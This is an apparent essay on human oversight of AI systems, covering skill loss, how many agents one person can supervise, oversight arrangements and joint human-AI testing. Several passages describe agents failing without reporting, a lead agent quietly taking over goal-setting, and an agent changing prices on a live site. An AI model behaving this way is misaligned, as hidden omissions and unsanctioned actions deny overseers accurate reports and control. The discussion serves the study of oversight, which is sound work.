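Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors do with and without it. They argue that doctors who stop practising one part of a task may be shifting their attention to other useful parts, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. However, a patient examined without AI may miss out on its help.

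The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If their decline was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. They may also have needed feedback on what they were missing, which the separate audits would provide.

Rotation moves people between doing a job and supervising a machine that does it. The Polish centres' alternation between days with and without AI was a rapid form of rotation, so the same doubt applies. Rotation also doesn't keep people up to date on the current job. An engineer who moved a database by hand last week doesn't know which tables the agent has finished today. A short briefing before a risky stage would help, much like the plant operators' early arrival.

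Simulation lets people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real. But both Air France copilots had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months before the accident. That exercise lacked the many messages they later faced, and their stall training took place at low altitude, when they were expecting the warning. BEA concluded that familiar scenarios can't reproduce the effect of surprise. Bainbridge had noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and concluded that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

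Simulation is easier with an AI agent than with an airliner, because a trainer can run the agent on a copy of the shop's database and plant an unannounced fault. The trainer can also time how long the engineer takes to notice the fault, understand it and act. If a well-practised engineer still needs 160 seconds and the harm becomes permanent after 90, the shop needs an undo period more than further training.

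## One person supervising many AI agents

The engineer who needed 160 seconds to take over the database move had only one agent to watch. With 20 agents, another may fail during those 160 seconds, and the engineer can deal with only one at a time.

### From a pair to a network

Hollnagel and Woods defined a joint cognitive system broadly enough to include many people and many machines, but most research on automation concerns one person and one machine. Levels of automation, for example, describe how the two share a single task. Even Lou and colleagues, writing about AI agents in 2026, take one person and one agent as their unit because a pair is easier to analyse.

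Naikar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that a pair of one person and one machine is the wrong unit of analysis for work such as fighting wildfires, in which several teams use many connected machines while conditions keep changing. They combine joint cognitive systems theory with two other approaches. One is distributed cognition, which traces how a job spreads across people, tools and surroundings. Edwin Hutchins, who developed it, watched ten people work out the position of a US Navy ship and found that none of them alone determined its progress. The other is self-organisation, which explains how a group rearranges itself without a plan or central coordinator. For instance, crews on US aircraft carriers shift from a rigid hierarchy to a flat, informal arrangement when circumstances demand it.

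The main example is a hypothetical ambulance service with an AI dispatcher. The AI sends the nearest first-aid crew to a broken leg and the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to a heart attack. A human dispatcher with time to think notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack than the resuscitation crew, and sends both there. Then a chemical accident injures hundreds of people. The human dispatchers direct specialised crews to the burns victims, while the AI keeps allocating ambulances to everyone else and works around the dispatchers' choices. Nobody planned this division of work, and it doesn't fit any single level of automation.

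Naikar and colleagues also identify a weakness in the joint view. An analyst who treats people and machines as a single unit has no obvious way to decide who should do what, or which skills each needs. This matters a great deal when one person runs 20 agents, because that person's attention is the scarcest resource. Naikar and colleagues propose a method called cognitive work analysis, which starts with what the work requires and only later asks who could do each part. As of 2023, nobody had demonstrated it on a self-organising team of people and AI.

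### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers had already tried to calculate how many machines one person can handle. In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out and gave a formula for it:

Fan-out = N/A + 1

N is neglect time, how long a machine works acceptably without attention. A is the attention it then needs before it can continue.

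If an agent works unattended for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of an engineer's time, it occupies the engineer for three minutes in every 15, so the engineer can run five such agents. Four agents work while the engineer attends to the fifth, and the "plus one" in the formula counts that fifth agent.

| Minutes unattended | Minutes of attention | Agents one person can run |
|---|---|---|
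| 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 240 | 3 | 81 |

Longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention simply by moving more slowly. It can also need instructions so elaborate that writing them uses up the time saved. If an engineer spends 30 minutes writing a brief that keeps an agent busy for four hours, fan-out is 9, not 81. Neglect time also depends on the person, since people who distrust a machine step in sooner.

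### Why 81 agents are too many

The formula treats attention as fixed, but attention grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which machine to help, recalling its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that plan as an instruction. They think recalling the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the machines become.

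An engineer returning to an agent after four hours has to remember what the job was and read what the agent has done. If that adds 20 minutes to the original three, fan-out falls from 81 to about 11.

This hidden effort is hard to time directly because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a machine. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure how many robots a person can keep going and use the formula to calculate the effort from that number. If an engineer whose agents work alone for 12 minutes can sustain only three of them, each agent must take 12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6 minutes of attention, even if the engineer spends only three of those minutes typing.

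The formula also assumes that the agents take turns. Five agents that each need three minutes of attention in every 15 fill all of the engineer's time, and if two need help at once, one has to wait. Suppose the working and attention times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 12 and three minutes. Queueing theory gives an average of 3.2 agents working at any moment, compared with four if they took perfect turns. On average, one agent is waiting, and the average wait is nearly four minutes. A wait that long is harmless if the agent has paused, but not if it is overwriting addresses 90 seconds before the backup runs.

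Software can help the engineer choose which agent to attend to first, but it needs a good measure of urgency. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, it shows the guard trees waving in the car park. Similarly, a system that puts the slowest robot first will keep showing the operator one with a broken wheel, which the operator would do better to abandon.

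The most serious omission is failures that share a cause. Agents often run on the same AI model, use the same login and read the same data. If an expired password stops all 81 agents and the engineer deals with them one by one, the last will wait four hours. A new password might restart them all, but first the engineer has to recognise that the 81 requests for help have the same cause.

An agent can also fail without asking for help. A robot may appear to be making good progress towards its target while driving into a dead end, and Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem. An AI agent that leaves out 3,000 customers without reporting it seems to need little attention, which raises its measured fan-out. The number of agents a person can keep under control may be much smaller than the number the formula estimates they can keep busy.

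### Longer tasks, scarcer attention

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It reports that public models now have a time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Putting 27 hours and three minutes of attention into the formula gives a misleading answer of 541 agents. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent may finish it much faster or slower. The agent also fails half the tasks of that length, so somebody has to check which ones failed, and checking 27 hours' worth of skilled work will usually take more than three minutes.

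In practice, agents have worked alone for much shorter periods. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the median stretch of work by Claude Code at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's figures are probably higher. If each agent works alone for 45 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of a person's attention, one person can run two agents.

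Anthropic's staff are a more recent example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

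Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that managing other agents grew from 10% to 22% of its staff's agent sessions in six months. These are shares of sessions, not hours, so they don't show how much of the working day this takes. Anthropic also develops the agents its staff use, and most companies rely on agents far less.

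Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees the report as another example of automation changing people's work. He also notes that it never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This matters because an idle agent may do little harm compared with one that spends four hours on the wrong job. A manager who treats every waiting agent as waste will push people to answer faster, and they will probably check less carefully.

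### What organisations add

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. For a company with many agents, this includes deciding who or what will watch them.

Suppose the online shop has 20 agents that handle 600 refund requests a day under one supervisor. The shop could add five kinds of oversight, and each would leave people handling different layers of Hollnagel's model (targeting, monitoring, regulating and tracking).

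| Arrangement | Example in the shop | Layers people still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that check agents | A second agent compares each refund with the order | Targeting, and monitoring of the checker's reports |
| Limits set in advance | No agent can pay out more than $500 | Targeting, and the part of regulating that the limit fixes beforehand |
| Escalation rules | Refunds above $100 go to the supervisor | Targeting throughout, with monitoring and regulating only in the referred cases |
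| Team leads | Four people supervise five agents each, or a lead agent directs all 20 | Targeting and monitoring with human leads, but only targeting with a lead agent |
| Incident review | Staff examine the week's wrong refunds every Friday | None while the refunds are going out, but targeting and the limits for the following week |

Agents do the tracking in every row. The checker is useful if it makes different mistakes from the agents it checks. If the agents get 2% of refunds wrong, they make 12 mistakes a day, and a checker that independently catches 90% of them misses about one. But if the checker reads the same outdated returns policy as the agents, it may approve all 12.

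Escalation rules can fail by sending the supervisor too many requests at once. If the rule normally refers 5% of requests and each takes three minutes, the supervisor spends an hour and a half a day on them. A batch of faulty coffee machines could lead to 200 referrals in one day, which would take ten hours. The rule therefore needs software that groups requests with the same cause, and a safe instruction for the agents to follow while they wait, such as holding the money.

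A lead agent saves the most human attention because the supervisor talks to one agent instead of 20. But the lead agent also plans, so it can take over part of the targeting without reporting it, as the agent moving the database did. Four human leads cost much more, but each can follow what their agents are doing.

Incident review comes too late for the customers involved, and the people who run the agents may not want to report their own failures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to address this by bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The company also proposes to track how well it oversees its agents' actions.

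### How air traffic controllers apply the theory

Air traffic controllers already manage many aircraft at once, and their international federation, IFATCA, has written guidance on AI. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) is based directly on Hollnagel and Woods. The federation wants technology that amplifies what controllers can do, with a human always in control. It rejects scales of automation levels because the top level removes the human, and it wants to replace the word "automation" with "technology".

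The guidance lists problems that AI could bring to European air traffic control, including lost skills, more surprises, and more things for controllers to keep track of at once. It also warns that the same tool can help at some times and do harm at others. An AI system that takes over routine tasks frees a busy controller for the difficult ones, but may leave a controller on a quiet shift with too little work to stay alert.

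IFATCA recommends four steps before a new system goes live. For an AI tool that proposes a new course when two aircraft are converging, they might look like this:

1. *Rationale.* Managers answer eight questions, including whether the tool solves the right problem, gives controllers an appropriate level of control, and could have unintended effects.
2. *Effects on skills.* A team rates the tool's effect on each part of the controllers' ten official competencies, from −2 to +2. It might score +2 for detecting conflicts and −1 for handling emergencies.
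3. *Study of the work.* A human factors specialist examines how controllers assess traffic, make decisions and recover from errors. The specialist observes them and runs simulations as well as asking them, because users don't always tell the full story.
4. *Testing.* Controllers try the tool on traffic situations that have really occurred, with the load rising to the maximum and bad weather included.

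It is hard to find a neutral judge for the second step. Controllers understand the work best and designers understand the tool best, but IFATCA acknowledges that controllers who oppose a tool may rate it unfairly. The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, so its claim that aviation can't do without human operators deserves some caution. Its main argument, that no designer can foresee every surprise, is a good reason to keep something in the system that can improvise, but it doesn't prove that only a person could do so. The federation says its findings have not yet been validated.

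IFATCA's position on responsibility is also incomplete. It holds that controllers, supervisors, designers, managers and politicians are jointly responsible for how the system performs, and that singling out one of them makes no sense. This protects controllers from being blamed for a bad design, but it doesn't settle who must answer to the passengers after an accident.

IFATCA notes that the official capacity of a block of airspace is often lower than its actual capacity, because nobody can fully predict severe weather. An employer could likewise set the number of AI agents per person below the calculated fan-out. In the earlier example with random timing, cutting the engineer's agents from five to three would reduce the average number working from 3.2 to 2.2. But the average wait for help would fall from nearly four minutes to less than a minute and a half, and the engineer would be free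 almost half the time.

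## Testing people and AI together

An employer who gives each engineer fewer agents still needs to know how many of the agents' mistakes the engineers will catch. Testing the agents or the engineers alone won't show this, because the result depends on what each does with the other's work.

### Why separate scores are not enough

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI on several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy stayed the same across tasks.

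| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People and AI together did worse than the AI alone on the reviews, but better than either did alone on the birds. Averaging their separate scores would have predicted 64% for the reviews and 77% for the birds.

Separate scores are a poor guide to how well a person and an AI will perform together. Suppose a person classifies 81 of 100 birds correctly and the AI 73. When they agree, the person keeps the answer, and when they disagree, the person picks one of the two. If they never misclassify the same bird, both are right about 54 birds and only one is right about each of the other 46. The pair could score anything from 54 to 100, depending on how well the person chooses. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also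 better at judging when to trust it.

Even a test of people and AI together can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to warn nurses about patients who are getting worse. The AI judges 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and misjudges 50. Nurses working alone are right about 80% of the patients in each group. With the AI, they are right about 90% of the patients it judges correctly and 30% of those it misjudges. Their average accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, which hides the drop among the 50 patients the AI misjudges.

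| Patients | Mistakes by nurses alone | Mistakes by nurses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 950 whom the AI judges accurately | 190 | 95 |
| 50 whom the AI misjudges | 10 | 35 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

Average accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, but mistakes about the 50 patients more than triple. The hospital makes 95 fewer mistakes about the other patients and 25 more about these 50. If each added mistake does more than 3.8 times as much harm as each avoided one, patients are worse off overall. This could easily happen if the AI mostly saves nurses from unnecessary checks but sometimes causes them to miss an emergency.

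### An experiment with nurses

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods measured this effect in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care.

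Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the help they got from the AI:

- no help
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Someone who judges patients well gives high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to the rest, so the researchers measured how well the ratings separated the two groups. They expressed the AI's effect as a percentage of the separation that participants achieved without it.

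Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% sounds impossible, but it means that the ratings had reversed. A simplified calculation with invented ratings shows how:

| | Average concern for emergencies | Average concern for other patients | Gap | Change in gap |
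|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | |
| Accurate prediction | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | +60% |
| Misleading prediction | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.4 | −110% |

At −100%, participants would be equally worried about both groups of patients, so their ratings would be useless. Beyond that point, they are more worried about the patients who are safe.

The algorithm had performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. Participants who saw a misleading prediction got these easy cases wrong, although someone who tested the two separately would have expected each to correct for the other's errors.

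Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that its effect "roundly overwhelmed" that of the annotations. This was probably partly because the bar gave participants an answer, while the annotations required them to work one out. In Woods and Sarter's terms, the contradiction was available but not observable. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping participants when the AI did well and hurting them when it did badly.

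Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI changed how participants assessed the patients, and that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They conclude from further analysis that participants had not become lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. The ratings show fairly directly that participants had trouble telling good predictions from bad. It is harder to establish that the AI changed how they assessed patients, since the ratings record only their conclusions and not their reasoning.

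The experiment provides limited evidence about hospitals. About 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, who took part through a course activity. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience protects people against bad predictions. The researchers built the tools themselves to represent products in use. Participants could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or look again an hour later, any of which might expose a bad prediction. Ten cases also can't show how often a real tool would mislead its users.

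Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on a field study of another early-warning system, CONCERN, which combines nurses' expertise with AI. In the study, the system shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. A tool can help patients on average and still make nurses worse at recognising the emergencies it misses, so a hospital needs to measure both effects.

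### How joint activity testing works

The nurse experiment is an example of joint activity testing, which Rayo's laboratory at Ohio State developed in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe its purpose as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge increases, so that testers can anticipate how they will respond to situations outside the test. For a hospital considering an early-warning tool, the procedure might go as follows:

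1. *Choose cases.* The testers collect past cases in which they know what happened to the patient, including difficult ones. The National Academies recommend observing and interviewing practitioners to learn what situations arise in their work.
2. *Vary how well the AI does.* The testers run the AI on these cases and select some where it does well, some where it is middling and some where it does badly.
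3. *Measure the pair.* Nurses judge the cases with and without the tool. Testing both ways on the same cases matters, because a case that confuses the AI may also be unusually hard for people.
4. *Compare the slopes.* The testers plot the nurses' performance against the AI's. A steep downward slope means that the nurses' judgment gets much worse as the AI does.
5. *Decide on deployment.* The hospital accepts the tool, rejects it, or pays for a redesign and tests it again.

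Suppose the hospital in the earlier example tests its tool against a redesigned version that displays its prediction less prominently:

| | AI does well | AI is middling | AI does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Nurses with the first tool | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Nurses with the redesigned tool | 86% | 80% | 70% |

If the AI does badly on 5% of patients and well on the rest, nurses are more accurate on average with the first tool (87%) than with the redesigned one (85.2%). But their accuracy drops by 60 percentage points between the best and worst cases with the first tool, compared with 16 points with the redesigned one. Among 50 patients whom the AI misjudges, nurses make 35 mistakes with the first tool and 15 with the redesigned one.

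The hospital can also use the slopes to decide when to withdraw a tool, which it could not do with a single average from the original test. An AI can start to do badly on more patients when the hospital begins treating different kinds of patients. The first tool loses its lead in average accuracy if the AI does badly on more than one patient in 11, and becomes worse than having no tool at more than one in six.

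Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* presents the graphs as a way to identify brittleness in rare but critical situations. However, a line drawn through the tested cases may slope gently even if performance collapses suddenly just beyond them. The graphs are therefore more reliable for comparing two tools on tested cases than for predicting what happens outside them.

Joint tests are slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and planning and analysing them takes expertise. Most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, which is far more practical for a hospital than 462 but leaves more uncertainty about each slope. Its researchers are writing software and a guide for simpler analyses, so developers can run these tests before changes become too expensive.

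In AI Frontiers, they also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and patches can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from the failures that remain. To test this, a hospital could add a sixth step in which nurses learn of the AI's mistake halfway through a case and testers measure how quickly the nurses correct their assessment.

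The researchers report that every technology they tested had looked impressive on its own, and that every joint test revealed significant vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to run joint tests, although the evidence comes from the people who developed the method. The results don't show whether hospitals that use the method harm fewer patients. In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues (2026) add that evaluations should be "naturalistic", among other aims. This is difficult to do inexpensively, because a realistic ward takes more people and time than ten cases on a screen.

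### Do explanations help?

The annotations in the nurse experiment were one kind of explanation. A study of skin diagnosis, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared several others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, give the design and results in an earlier version. (The lead researcher is Xuhai Xu, not the Wei Xu who proposed human-AI joint cognitive systems.)

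The study had two main groups. In the first, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 pictures as showing either an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 cases of skin disease and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each case. The AI diagnosed 79% of these cases correctly on average.

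The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three added an explanation: a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar pictures, or a written argument from the language model GPT-4V. GPT-4V wrote its argument after a separate image model had made the prediction, so a wrong prediction came with a plausible argument for it.

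The AI raised the average accuracy of people without medical training from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| Display | Change when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

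Written explanations produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, but only because the AI was right on ten of every 12 pictures. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, written explanations would do more harm than good when its accuracy was below about 61%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

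The physicians, by contrast, got the first diagnosis right in about 33% of cases with AI, up from 11.5% without it, and wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. With written explanations, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

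Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from wrong advice. The stronger evidence for this is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians' fairly steady scores are weaker evidence. The physicians diagnosed only 11.5% of cases correctly, so following wrong advice could not have lowered their scores much.

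The study also counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong where the AI was wrong. Most participants saw only two or three such cases, and people who would have got them wrong without the AI were counted too. This weakens the finding that the most deferential people were also the worst at the task alone, because the measure would tend to produce that pattern anyway.

Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, like the intensive-care doctors who wrote down a dose first. The other half saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Participants deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among people without medical training (not statistically significant after adjustment) and by 19 points among physicians given written explanations.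 The result mildly supports asking for a person's judgment first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

Explanations have worked better in some other studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations, but while 34 of them improved, 20 got worse. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment with radiologists that covered 2,020 assessments. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step explanations led to the most accurate diagnoses in this experiment, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely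 to follow wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations make an AI safer, and has to test the particular format with the people who will use it, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

### The results of hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different measures.

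On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that knew which did better alone could usually have got a better result by using only that one.

The results differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most of the experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. This second figure is based on only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, as with the birds, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

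In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. The average therefore describes one common arrangement and is weak evidence about the designs that came out of the dispute over function allocation.

These experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

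The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the studies did not test the AI alone. Without that test, a study can show that a tool helps people, but not whether people with the tool do better than the tool alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, although a second AI system checked more.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which agrees with the few earlier experiments. Explanations had made no detectable difference in 2024 but were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither pattern proves a cause, because studies that divided the work or added explanations may have differed in other ways. An average gain from explanations could also hide losses like those Xuhai Xu's participants suffered when the AI was wrong.

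### From advice to agents that act

Almost all of this evidence concerns AI that gives advice. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) place AI systems on a range from tools that react to requests to partners that make decisions themselves. Results from one end of this range may not hold at the other.

People who see a plausible answer have trouble recognising that it is wrong, and this general finding probably carries over from taking advice to supervising an agent. Programmers who missed silent defects in an agent's code had the same trouble. The size of the effect is much less certain, because supervising an agent differs from taking advice in ways that could make mistakes more or less harmful.

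A nurse can prevent the harm from a wrong prediction by ignoring it, but an agent keeps working when an engineer ignores it. The nurse also has the patient's data on the screen, whereas the engineer may know little about the job except what the agent reports. However, an agent's mistake can show up in its results while there is still time to undo it, and a participant who rates ten separate cases never gets that chance to correct a mistake.

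A joint test of an agent and its supervisor therefore has to follow a whole job. The online shop could test engineers as they supervise the agent that cuts prices on the preview site. In a good run, the agent finishes correctly. In a middling run, it skips 200 products with incomplete records and mentions this in its report. In a bad run, its login expires and the new session changes prices on the live site.

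| What to measure | How to measure it in the shop |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the engineer notices the skipped products and the change of site |
| Time | Minutes from the first wrong live price until the engineer stops the agent |
| Harm | Orders that customers could have placed at wrong prices |
| Recovery | Whether the engineer restores the live prices and finishes the job on the preview site |
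| Needless intervention | How often engineers stop the agent in the good run |
| Attention | Minutes the engineer spends on each run |

The shop would compare these results with those of engineers changing prices without an agent and of the agent changing them without an engineer. It could also test which of two displays leads to less harm in the bad run. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands covered a small part of this list. It measured whether people rejected a single bad action, but not whether they could rescue a job that had gone wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds for when people should defer to an AI or override it, and measurements like these would help the shop choose them.

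Such a test is harder to control with an agent than with a set of patient records, because the same agent may do the job differently each time. Testers therefore need to plant the fault or replay a recorded run until the engineer steps in. After that, the agent has to respond live, because its reaction to a correction is part of the test.

Realistic tests also take a long time. If one job in 50 goes wrong and each takes two hours, an engineer would supervise an average of 100 hours of work for every failure. Testers can save time by making every third run fail, but the engineers will expect trouble and watch more closely than they would at work. Planting canaries in ordinary jobs, on a copy of the shop's data, is a faster compromise.

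Short tests also miss how supervision changes over months. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments with people and AI and called for more long-term studies in real workplaces. AI agents change over time, as do the people who supervise them. A new model may fix the login fault but introduce one the engineers have never seen, so the shop should keep its recorded failures, add new ones as they occur, and repeat a smaller test before each major update.

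## Whether people steer a joint system that performs well

The online shop's joint tests could show that its agent does better without the engineers. A shop that cares only about results should then take the engineers off the job. Wei Xu and the air traffic controllers' federation both draw on joint cognitive systems theory and insist that humans lead, but they added that requirement to the theory themselves.

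### The argument for removing the person

The argument has five steps:

1. The theory judges a system by joint control.
2. Joint control doesn't depend on whether people or machines do the steering.
3. On some tasks, AI alone keeps to the goals better than people and AI do together.
4. On those tasks, the system performs better without the person.
5. The theory therefore doesn't by itself require human control.

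Steps 1 and 2 follow from the functional definition, under which even an AI agent and a database can form a joint system without a person. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues support step 3, since people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Those experiments may have left out rare failures, where a person might help most, but the conclusion requires step 3 to be true for only one task.

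Suppose the shop's refund agents get 12 of 600 requests wrong each day when they work alone, and 18 when a supervisor reviews every decision. By this measure the shop should remove the supervisor. The owner can still maintain human control by setting the refund policy, reading a sample of decisions every week, and changing the policy if it works badly. If the owner stops reading the sample, though, the shop has joint control without human control, and the agents may apply the policy perfectly for a year after it has stopped suiting the customers.

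Earlier automation can also cause poor human performance. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe a vicious cycle in which automation erodes people's skills and awareness, and organisations respond to the resulting mistakes with more automation. A joint test measures people after any such erosion, so it may count against a supervisor who would have been useful with regular practice.

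### Three replies

Somebody has to choose the target for Ashby's regulator, however good it is at reaching one. But choosing a target once isn't enough to steer the system, because people can lose track of how the AI interprets it. An owner who tells the agents to "keep customers happy", for example, leaves them to decide what counts as happy. An AI that understands retail better than the owner may also propose the target itself, and the owner may agree for lack of a better idea.

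Another reply is that people cover situations the AI wasn't built for, as Rasmussen expected of supervisors in the 1980s. This reply weakens as AI improves, because such situations become rarer and people get less practice with them. A less capable person can still help by making different mistakes from the AI. But in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people caught only six of the 116 that the automated check had missed. An organisation that relies on this reply has to keep testing whether it is still true.

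A third reply is that human authority has value apart from performance. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what AI designers can learn from aviation, concedes that machines may predict and diagnose more accurately. It still recommends a clear hierarchy with the human in charge, partly because the human has to answer for the result. Democracies make a similar choice when they let citizens vote on questions that experts understand better.

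More capable AI doesn't refute this reply, which never depended on people performing better, but it does mean giving up more performance to keep people in charge. In the refund example, keeping the supervisor leads to six extra mistakes a day, and the shop might reasonably decide that human authority isn't worth that many. In a hospital, the extra mistakes could kill people. Anyone who uses this reply therefore has to say for which decisions human authority is worth the extra mistakes. People also have to be able to use that authority. An official with three minutes for each file adds little accuracy and doesn't really decide anything.

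A designer can include human control among the system's goals, for example by requiring that the owner can reverse any refund policy within an hour. Joint testing can then show whether the system meets this goal. The reason for the goal still has to come from ethics, law or politics.

### Who sets the goal, the criteria and the stopping point

When AI does most of the work, the division of tasks no longer shows who is in charge. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes carrying out operations from "cognitive governance", which covers setting the goal and criteria, deciding the next step, choosing when to stop, and making the final judgment.

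For example, the shop's owner might use an agent to decide which of 40 suppliers to drop. In both versions below, the agent does all the searching, calculating and writing.

| Function | The owner governs | The agent governs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The owner wants fewer late deliveries | The owner asks the agent to "sort out the suppliers", and it decides to cut costs |
| Criteria | The owner counts a delivery as late after two days | The agent ranks suppliers by price |
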